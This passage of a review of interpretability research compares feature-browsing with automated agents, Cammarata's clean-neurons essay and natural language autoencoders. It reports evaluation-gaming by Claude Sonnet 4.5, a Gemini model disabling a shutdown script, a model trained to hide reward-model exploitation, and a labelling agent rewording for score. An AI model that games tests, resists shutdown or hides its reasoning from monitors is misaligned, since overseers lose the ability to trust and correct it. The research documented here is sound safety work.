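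Mixture-of-experts models may also be unusually easy to interpret. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the gap widened as the router chose fewer experts. Part of the reason may be that the router has already sorted the text. If it sends mainly legal documents to one expert, a neuron there that responds to any formal phrase would look like a neuron for legal language. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. But inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

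A description that relies on the router's sorting can still be right in practice, because the neuron never runs on text the router sends elsewhere. But its success gives little reason to expect the same in a dense model.

The rising neuron counts arguably strengthen the case for having agents do the reading. At a minute per neuron, it would take a person almost 4,800 hours to look up all 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token. If networks are less clean than Goodfire claims, people will find them even harder to read by hand.

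#### What the descriptions can predict

Tigges and colleagues then studied what individual neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and which later ones use its output. They grouped each neuron's firings into "modes" according to the function they serve. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) adds separate support, finding that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

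Research agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions in ordinary language. The researchers gave each description to a judge model and tested what the model could do with it.

In the detection test, the judge predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the non-activating passages were random text. This shows that the descriptions identify roughly the right subject, but random text is easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron fires on mentions of Colorado and an agent describes it as responding to American states. The test has 100 passages that activate the neuron and 100 random ones, three of which mention another state. The judge correctly accepts the 100 activating passages and wrongly accepts those three, so its accuracy is 98.5%. If the random passages were instead about Utah, Texas and other states, the judge would accept every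 one and its accuracy would fall to 50%, the same as guessing.

EleutherAI distinguishes a description's recall, the share of activating passages it covers, from its precision, the share of covered passages that activate the neuron. Random text tests recall well but precision poorly. Near misses test precision better. When Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent studied a feature that seemed to be about video, it wrote sentences about music videos to see whether the word "video" alone would activate it. It didn't, and the agent concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence.

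The simulation test asks for more. The judge used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where it fires strongly. The researchers then measured how much of the damage from switching the neuron off these predictions could undo. In outline, the score is

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{off}} - D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{off}} - D_{\text{best}}}$$

where *D*ₒff is the damage to the model with the neuron off, *D*ₛᵢₘ is the damage that remains when the judge's predictions stand in for it, and *D*_best is what remains after the best repair possible in the test. The descriptions achieved 73%. Because this is a share of the repairable damage, the share of all the damage could be lower. If switching off a neuron did 10 units of damage and the best repair could undo 8 of them, a score of 73% would mean undoing 5.84 units.

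This resembles OpenAI's ablation score from 2023. It is better evidence than a correlation because it weights each error by how much the error disturbs the model. It still doesn't show that the description explains the neuron's function. For example, OpenAI's neuron for full stops would pass with only the label "full stops".

For the last test, input synthesis, the judge wrote new text intended to activate the neuron. Some of this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, a thousand times as much text as Delphi's standard run uses. This is impressive because a label based on an accidental feature of the top examples would be a poor guide to writing stronger ones. But one successful passage reveals little about what else activates the neuron. A success of this kind misled MAIA, the earlier agent for image models.

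Together, the tests gave far more favourable results than OpenAI got for GPT-2 XL in 2023, but agents may account for only part of the difference. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the 2023 explainer worked from just five 64-token passages per neuron. Its score was also a correlation, which can't be compared directly with detection accuracy. Goodfire studied a much newer model, whose neurons may be easier to describe.

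#### Which texts to test on

Four days after the paper appeared, testingthewaters (2026) objected in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results depend on the documents used. Researchers want to understand a model's internals largely to explain or anticipate unexpected behaviour, so descriptions that work on familiar text may succeed where they are least needed. The post proposes that an explanation of what the model will do should, at minimum, be more informative than reading the prompt.

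It also suggests harder material, such as a randomly generated puzzle in which the model must learn the rules from a series of observations and predict the next one. Other suggestions include gibberish, the rare "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, jailbreaks, and the system prompts and constitutions that developers emphasise in training. A neuron that seems to detect only Colorado in ordinary prose could do something else in any of this material.

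Input synthesis partly answers this objection, since the judge writes text that the corpus doesn't contain, but it works from the existing description and is unlikely to find an unrelated use. The objection also applies to people browsing Neuronpedia, who start from top examples in a fixed corpus and would need to type in jailbreaks and gibberish to learn how a feature responds to them. An agent could run thousands of such inputs overnight if its designers thought to include them.

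### The Oxford agenda

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda published by Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford in January 2026, proposes a division of labour in which people would judge a model's reasoning but never have to look at its features. Answering the agenda's eight research questions would let a user go from a plain-language question about a model's behaviour to a tested change inside the model. There is no finished system yet.

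Barez's main example is a general practitioner who uses a model to help with diagnosis. The model suggests a condition and the doctor asks why. The proposed system explains that the model linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a small group for whom the usual assumption doesn't hold, and says so.

An agent would then turn the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals and look for the features, neurons or circuits responsible. It would try several ways of editing them, compare the side effects, and make the least harmful edit permanent. Finally, it would report what it had changed and check that the model could still consider iron deficiency in other patients.

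The doctor doesn't need to know how the model works. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice a mistake, so an explanation that persuaded the doctor to trust a wrong diagnosis would count as a failure. Detection scores can't measure this, because a label may predict activations well and still be useless to a doctor.

Another example shows, perhaps unintentionally, why the expert matters. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The system finds that features for lung infection were strongly active while those for air travel and jet lag were inactive. Barez concludes that the model favoured a worst-case diagnosis over a more probable one. Many doctors would worry about a blood clot in the lung, which can cause both symptoms and is a known risk of long flights. An agent that strengthened the jet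 lag features would have pushed the model towards a dangerous answer.

The doctor can catch that error because it is a medical one, but can't tell whether the model relied on a feature for iron deficiency or whether that feature was mislabeled. The agent's tests would catch some of these mistakes, because editing a feature that played no part should leave the diagnosis unchanged. In other cases, the edit might change the diagnosis for a reason the label doesn't describe, and because the edits are permanent, the change would also affect later patients.

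## The case for people continuing to browse

Someone has to decide which tests an agent should run and what a good description should contain, even if Barez's doctor never has to look at a feature. Defenders of browsing argue that researchers learn this by looking at features themselves. A score measures only what its designers thought of. A person reading without a fixed question can notice something they left out and turn it into a question for an agent.

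### Looking before there is a question

Chris Olah, a founder of mechanistic interpretability, has defended this kind of work for years. *Zoom In* (2020), which he wrote with Cammarata and others, compares the close study of neurons to early work with the microscope. Olah and Adam Jermyn have since argued that interpretability researchers are still working out their goals. The two want researchers to have room to explore without benchmarks, fixed metrics or settled conventions about what counts as a result.

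Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gives newcomers similar advice. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he treats exploration as a separate stage that comes before testing hypotheses, because researchers often start without knowing which questions are worth asking.

The argument for browsing matters most for safety, because a benchmark can cover only the problems someone anticipated. Elhage and colleagues noted in a 2021 paper, which testingthewaters quotes, that developers and users keep discovering new capabilities in large models, including harmful ones, years after training. Researchers disagree about how much of interpretability's value lies in finding unanticipated problems, with estimates from about a third to nearly all. If the higher estimates are right, a laboratory that replaced browsing with a fixed list of questions would lose most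 of that value, unless its agents could also explore.

### Cammarata's change of mind

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) is the best recent example of what people can learn by browsing. He published it after many months of studying neurons and circuits in image and language models, and he presents it as an informal essay and a working hypothesis. It rejects a view he had helped establish, that superposition mixes concepts almost arbitrarily, so researchers need something like an SAE before they can study a network.

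Measurements supported the older view. Cammarata started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons, and by the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of them were interpretable. This matches the count in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, where GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half the variance in activation (a simulation score of roughly 0.71 or higher) for just 5,203 of 307,000 neurons.

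People had done no better by hand. When Bricken and colleagues studied their small one-layer model in 2023, a rater scored its neurons from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. So at that point, the results from human readers and the automated project agreed.

Neurons in many recent models can activate negatively as well as positively, and the two directions may respond to different things. A "pole", as inneratom-ai explains, is one sign of a neuron's activation. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

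The 1.7% and 90% figures can't be compared directly because they measure different things in different models. The first is the share of neurons whose explanations passed a prediction test, while the second is an estimate, from preliminary audits, of the share of poles that have a coherent function. Counting poles separately also raises the second figure, since a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and to something unrelated when negative counts as two coherent poles.

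Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the percentage either. It depends on how far into the weak activations an auditor reads and whether they count closely related idioms in two languages as one job or two. He kept a rough number in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without it.

### Why things share a neuron

Cammarata cares more about why different things end up in the same neuron. One neuron in the essay first detected the letters "iy". It grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. Anyone who saw only the finished neuron's top examples might reasonably call it polysemantic. A detection score wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it depends on when the neuron fires and not on how it came to fire there.

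An imaginative reader can connect almost any two things through a chain of small steps, so this explanation is worth little unless it can be tested. If the neuron's response to "do it yourself" grew out of its response to "diy", it should respond to "diy" first, and a researcher can check this by saving copies of the model during training. Cammarata first described the idea in a 2021 paper, before he had watched any neurons develop. He has since watched them and reports that the idea holds everywhere he has looked.

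He also ran an experiment on InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that Olah, Cammarata and others used for much of the early work in the field. They had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added ordinary architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

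He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This doesn't fit the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated things together, which predicts that neurons in the smallest versions would mix unrelated things the most.

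This is stronger evidence than a set of well-chosen example neurons, because Cammarata changed the network and observed the effect. When he retrained the original design, he also followed the least legible neurons he could find, and they too seemed to spread into neighbouring territory. "Easy to interpret" is still a judgement, but he has put the improved network online for others to browse.

### The Titanic neuron

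One of the language-model neurons in the essay responds to the Titanic. An automated tool that judged each firing by its context indicated that the neuron also responded to unrelated things. Cammarata looked at those cases and found that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

Language models are trained to predict the next token, so a neuron may fire because of a word that hasn't appeared yet. For example, a neuron might fire on "little" in "the children climbed into the little boat". Nothing up to that point concerns ships, so a tool that stops there will find no link to the Titanic, but someone who reads one more word will see it immediately. A score could have shown that the label "Titanic" predicted these firings badly, but it would be just as low if the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

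This is easy to fix by including the words that follow, or the list of tokens that the neuron promotes. An agent with that information could check every neuron in the model for the same pattern. The person's contribution was to suspect that the tool was at fault rather than the neuron. Cammarata reports that the "unrelated jobs" he examines in depth almost always turn out to be something like this.

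Some difficulties remain even when the tool improves. The Titanic neuron also activates weakly on other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. A reader has to decide whether these weak activations serve the same function as the strong ones, and two careful readers could disagree.

### The car circuit

The original mistake also came from people browsing features. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah were tracing connections in InceptionV1 when they found that a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. *Zoom In* presented this circuit as the original example of superposition.

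If that interpretation is right and the network has stored the car among the dog neurons, some later neuron must read that combination to recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron does. He and Olah had seen the car signal enter the dog neurons and assumed that it was recovered later. He now regards the connections as ordinary generalization and composition. This was the only such circuit they showed and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

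Another well-known example was a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. An introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what are polysemantic neurons*, explains how researchers tested whether the two had something in common. If the neuron were responding to sleekness, for example, images generated to activate it strongly should include other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets. In such experiments, researchers found only cats and cars, and concluded that the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

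Cammarata now thinks that the neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The earlier researchers may have paid more attention to the objects in the pictures than to their outlines. A good test would be to show the neuron V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car. Even if the explanation passes, it won't account for other odd pairings. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions vision neurons that fire on "poetry" and "dice", for example.

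The mistake about the car circuit lasted about seven years. This is a drawback of the freedom that Olah and Jermyn defend, since a field without agreed tests can easily follow the impressions of its best-known researchers. Although a person found the error, a simple check was enough to expose it. An agent told to list every neuron that recovers the car feature from the dog neurons would have found none. The episode is therefore a stronger argument for looking further than for having a person do it.

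An argument that doesn't involve browsing gives some support to Cammarata's conclusion. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects language models to use something like superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, but not in the MLP neurons. Features in superposition interfere with each other a little, and Linsefors argues that using superposition everywhere would create too much noise. The residual stream also needs compression much more than the MLP neurons do.

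Linsefors also cites an empirical result from Goodfire, whose method for breaking down a model's weights found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. Goodfire is Cammarata's own company, so this evidence isn't fully independent. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read neurons directly but would still need SAEs for the residual stream, so both neuron pages and SAE feature pages would be worth browsing.

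### How other researchers reacted

Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a prominent researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". Enthusiasts hoped that seeing how models think would let researchers find out why agents go rogue, and stop them. Altman's interest was also commercial. The Information reports that he was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire.

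MIT Technology Review's article, *“We were looking at it wrong”*, includes several less favourable reactions. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. The first complaint was fair in October, when Cammarata had promised technical results on modern language models but not yet published them. Tigges and colleagues have since supplied some in their companion paper. The second is harder to rebut, because a researcher can know what each neuron responds to without knowing why the model gave a particular answer.

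Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center similarly wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% are estimates of different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Someone can identify the Titanic neuron's function without being able to explain how the model answers a question about shipwrecks, because the answer depends on many neurons working together.

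*Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. If they matter a great deal, reading neurons one at a time will leave most of the work undone. Even a small model such as Qwen3-8B has nearly 98 billion possible pairs of neurons. Neither people nor agents could examine every pair, so they would need some way to choose which ones to look at.

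Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. He also objected that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far. Nanda values open-ended exploration himself, so his doubts are about Cammarata's conclusions, not about browsing itself. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and doesn't present them as a full solution.

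### What would be left for people to read

Cammarata contrasts two ways of doing interpretability. In one, researchers study the network's own neurons and circuits, watch data flow through them, and run "experiments at agentic scale" to test their explanations. In the other, they start with a list of features they expect to find and build increasingly sophisticated tools to extract them. He favours the first, which puts him at odds with much of the work on SAEs. He doesn't oppose automation or propose that people do all the reading, and agents wrote the descriptions in the companion paper.

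Even the neurons the agents can't explain would be too many for one person to examine. If 2 to 4% of the poles in Qwen3-8B remained unexplained, there would be about 18,000 to 35,000 left. At ten minutes each, they would take between 2,900 and 5,900 hours.

People could learn a lot from a small sample. In an eight-hour day, someone could read 48 randomly chosen cases in which the tools had failed. If a single blind spot, such as ignoring the next word, caused 10% of all failures, the reader would have an over 99% chance of seeing at least one example that day. If it caused only 1%, the chance would be about 38%, and the reader would need several more days to be fairly sure of seeing one.

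These are only the odds that an example appears in the sample. The reader also has to recognise it. Cammarata recognised "boat" after months of studying neurons, but a person who reads 48 cases a year may miss such an example.

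## The case that reading features one by one is in decline anyway

If researchers no longer needed a catalogue of features, neither people nor agents would have much reason to read through one. Some researchers now start from a specific problem, such as a model that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, and use whatever method solves it. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which built some of the largest sets of SAE features, have both moved in this direction.

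### Starting from a problem

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why the Google DeepMind team changed course. Their main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

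The method needed two prompts and no labelled features. SAEs did no better, although Nanda and colleagues say that in 2024 they would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier. They also say the direction might have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case the steering would have caused some of what it seemed to reveal, but they doubt that this happened.

Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been disabling a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. Once they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't investigate further.

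### What the two teams gave up

The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 trying to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features. In hindsight, Nanda and colleagues could not say how useful a smaller error was if it never reached zero. They learned more from practical tests, several of which went badly. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't.

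The team therefore cut back its SAE research and gave up its goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. Nanda and colleagues still call SAEs a powerful tool for finding things nobody was looking for, but think that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset for it. That exploratory use is close to browsing, so the team's decision is only limited evidence against it. Google DeepMind also released the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs in the same year.

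In the post, Nanda and colleagues give less credit to feature pages as evidence. They put more weight on a steering experiment that changes how often the model resorts to blackmail than on a feature whose page suggests it represents evaluation awareness, even if that feature has a measurable effect on the model.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal used to be a full understanding of neural networks, which it pursued by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring models for misaligned thinking they don't express and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

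One reason is that a model's written reasoning may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that the team now has real incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. A catalogue of everything a model could represent is at best a starting point for an investigator who wants to know what it was representing when it acted.

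### Room for curiosity

Both teams still support basic science. Lindsey's update keeps a place for research on how models think and generalise. Nanda and colleagues want some of the field to follow pure curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how much. They expect too many researchers to choose curiosity-driven work anyway, because most enjoy it.

Nanda and colleagues limit free exploration to about two weeks, after which they look for an objective test of whatever they found. A researcher who has found no test may extend the period once. This limit would have ruled out some good work. A project with Lindsey's team on Claude's assistant character ran for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction for that character. Nanda and colleagues admire the team's results but attribute them partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most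 researchers don't have.

One commenter on the post objects that important discoveries seldom come with a plan for how they will be used, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to supply one. Nanda and colleagues concede that their approach might sacrifice breakthroughs, and one of their own examples supports the commenter. Two researchers they supervised were studying false answers with SAEs when they looked around and happened to find features that seemed to fire on names the model knew facts about. They confirmed that the features were important by steering with them, which could make the model invent an answer or say that it didn't know.

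The DeepMind team also browses other material. It read transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, looking for odd behaviour, and found signs of frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". Nanda and colleagues say this reading was much less productive before they had a goal in mind.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a newer method that tries to skip the catalogue of features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns the activations at a single token directly into a few short paragraphs, so nobody has to label features first.

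The method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives the list of activations at one token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The researchers insert the activations into its prompt in the place where the numbers for an ordinary word would go. The second model, the activation reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to work out the original numbers. If *h* is the original list and *z* the description, the error is

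$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big], \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. Both models train on this error at the same time. The reconstructor learns in the ordinary way, by adjusting its output towards the right answer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activations and earns a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction.

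Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\big]}$$

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation *h̄*, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The error doesn't measure whether the description makes sense to a person. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text even as their scores improved. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write summaries of what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries and the reconstructor to read them. This training alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

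The researchers admit that this prompt "leads the witness". Before the main training began, the descriptions already sounded like an account of a model's thoughts, so the fact that they still do is weak evidence that they are right. The rise in the score is better evidence, if the extra information is in the meaning of the words and not in some hidden code. When the researchers tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

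They also tested whether the descriptions identify something the model uses. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA description at the line break already mentioned one. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. Steering the model with the difference between the two made it switch to "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time, and some of the lines came out odd.

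### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced it with "champagne". The model seemed to have persistently treated the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers. They searched the training data and found such examples.

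People hope for this sort of surprise when they browse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation. But they started from a strange transcript, so the audit doesn't show that NLAs can find a problem nobody has noticed.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and was relying on that. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an answer, and found features for numbers ending in 91 competing with one for numbers ending in 92. The team still needed interpretable features to confirm what the new tool suggested.

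The audit also looked for cases in which the model recognised a test without saying so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the description of any of them referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives a rate of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26% for a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

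Because one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, the measure is sensitive to rare mistakes. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test in one description out of 200, the measure would flag about 22% of transcripts by chance. The low rate on real conversations suggests that such mistakes are far rarer, at least in everyday text. The rate also changed as expected in experiments. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised it on all six evaluations the researchers tried, steering the model away lowered it, and more realistic prompts never raised it.

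It can miss things too. In the blackmail test, the NLA measure detected suspicion of a test less often than the model stated it openly. This is partly because the measure sampled only 50 tokens from a reply several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it.

### Agents with the new tool

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to agents investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This version was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide the reason. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting the biases.

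Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with NLAs won 12 to 15% of the time and agents without NLAs won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not help; they had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the idea that connected those habits. Unlike an SAE, which can show only the patterns it has learned, a verbalizer can describe an unfamiliar combination in words.

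This is probably the best evidence that reading features has had its day, but the advantage was narrow:

- NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.
- When agents could search only the pretraining documents, which included the invented study, search worked well by itself and NLAs added nothing.
- An NLA trained on a later layer described individual habits but never mentioned reward models.
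- The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it already had some knowledge of the study in its weights.

The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. The change is defensible, but it favours a tool that provides such evidence.

An agent that succeeds about one time in seven or eight would need roughly 14 to 18 independent runs for a 90% chance of at least one correct report. A real audit would have no answer key to show which report was correct, so someone would have to read them all and test the most promising.

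### Fluent text that is wrong

A visitor to a feature page can check the label against the passages below it. An NLA description comes with no such evidence and may contain made-up details. One description of the carrot poem, for example, included an invented quotation from the text, "Wearing my white jacket".

To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model check each claim against the text. The NLA made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific ones. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Most of the false claims were at least related to the subject, which makes them harder to spot than unrelated ones.

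The researchers tried to use the reconstructor to detect false claims in descriptions. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge single claims reliably. Checking for repetition was more practical, because claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The team now reads for recurring themes and distrusts isolated details.

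All of these checks compare claims about the text with the text itself, but there is no such source for checking a claim that the model is suspicious or planning to deceive. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that NLAs fail both as explanations and as monitors, because nobody can trace a description to a particular part of the activations and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts it is supposed to report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede both points. The Russian case shows that a description can still be useful if it leads to evidence elsewhere, so the second objection is too strong for investigations, but it is more serious for routine monitoring, where people may not follow up. SAEs don't avoid the problem entirely, since they can yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*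 (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### New things to browse

NLAs produce far more text than they explain. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript, at 500 tokens per description, would yield five million tokens. At 250 words a minute and three quarters of a word per token, a person would need about 250 hours to read them. Even the 50 descriptions from each transcript in the audit would take about 75 minutes per transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect agents to search and summarise this text, which again raises the question of who checks the agents.

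People can already browse NLAs for several open models on Neuronpedia, alongside its feature pages. The site also hosts a demonstration of the J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as an improved way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. With these tools, a user starts with a piece of text and sees how the model represents it, whereas a feature page starts with one pattern and collects examples of it from many texts. Starting with the text is better for understanding a strange answer, but it doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, such as the path from the Golden Gate Bridge to Alcatraz and Lake Tahoe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs can't currently show that kind of structure.

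The older catalogues are also still in use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) was published ten days before Lindsey's update. It chose neurons for safety work by their top passages, their automated descriptions and the concepts a similar lens associated with them. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods did. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, so the project used a neuron catalogue without needing a person to browse it.

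## Whether agents describe features as well as experts do

People and agents both depend on descriptions when they search a catalogue of features. Parkhamchuk and Payne ran the most direct test of whether agents write these descriptions as well as people do, in late 2025 for SPAR, a mentored research programme in AI safety. They checked the labels of a standard pipeline, built an agent to correct the faults they found, and had interpretability researchers label some features by hand. The researchers' labels scored far below the agent's, but Parkhamchuk and Payne still think the researchers' labels were better.

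### Faults in 50 labels

The audit covered the first 50 features of an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each feature, Parkhamchuk and Payne obtained one label from EleutherAI's Delphi pipeline and one from a person. They required each label to cover most of the feature's activations, take one or two short sentences, stay accurate on edge cases and weak activations, draw a clear boundary, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. A label failed if it missed any of these five requirements.

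By this standard, 19 of the 50 Delphi labels (38%) failed:

- Seven had the wrong sensitivity, meaning they were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described what activates a feature when its main role is to promote certain next tokens.
- Two were factually wrong. One gave "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or long-winded. One spent 89 words listing days of the week and time ranges, where 14 were enough to describe dates and times in formal event announcements.

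The sample had only 50 features, so the true failure rate for the layer could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. Parkhamchuk and Payne also both wrote the requirements and graded the labels. Delphi doesn't give its explainer the list of promoted tokens, so the seven missed output effects were close to inevitable. Excluding those seven, 12 labels (24%) failed, which is still a lot for labels that many visitors will read without checking.

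### An agent built around those faults

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and had tools to address these faults. It could fetch examples from any part of the activation range, fetch passages that don't activate the feature, and test its own sentences to get the sensitivity right. It could also find output effects by reading the promoted tokens and steering the model being studied, with an automatic search for a strength that changed the output without producing gibberish. Another tool ran Delphi's scoring on a draft label. Parkhamchuk and Payne added a tool for saving observations after noticing that the agent lost track of early findings during long runs.

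The tools helped with some of the features Delphi had mislabelled. Delphi attributed one feature to the preposition "on", presumably because of phrases like "on TV", but the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television. Parkhamchuk and Payne also found the agent's labels shorter and easier to read than Delphi's. When the agent's label was wrong, it tended to be too specific, while Delphi's tended to be vague but correct.

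But the agent seldom steered, because describing an output effect didn't raise its score. In one run, it tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its answer 45 times without collecting more evidence, to gain 2%. In other runs, it found a correct description partway through and kept refining until it had a worse one. Its labels also came to resemble Delphi's as Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, because the scoring rewarded that style.

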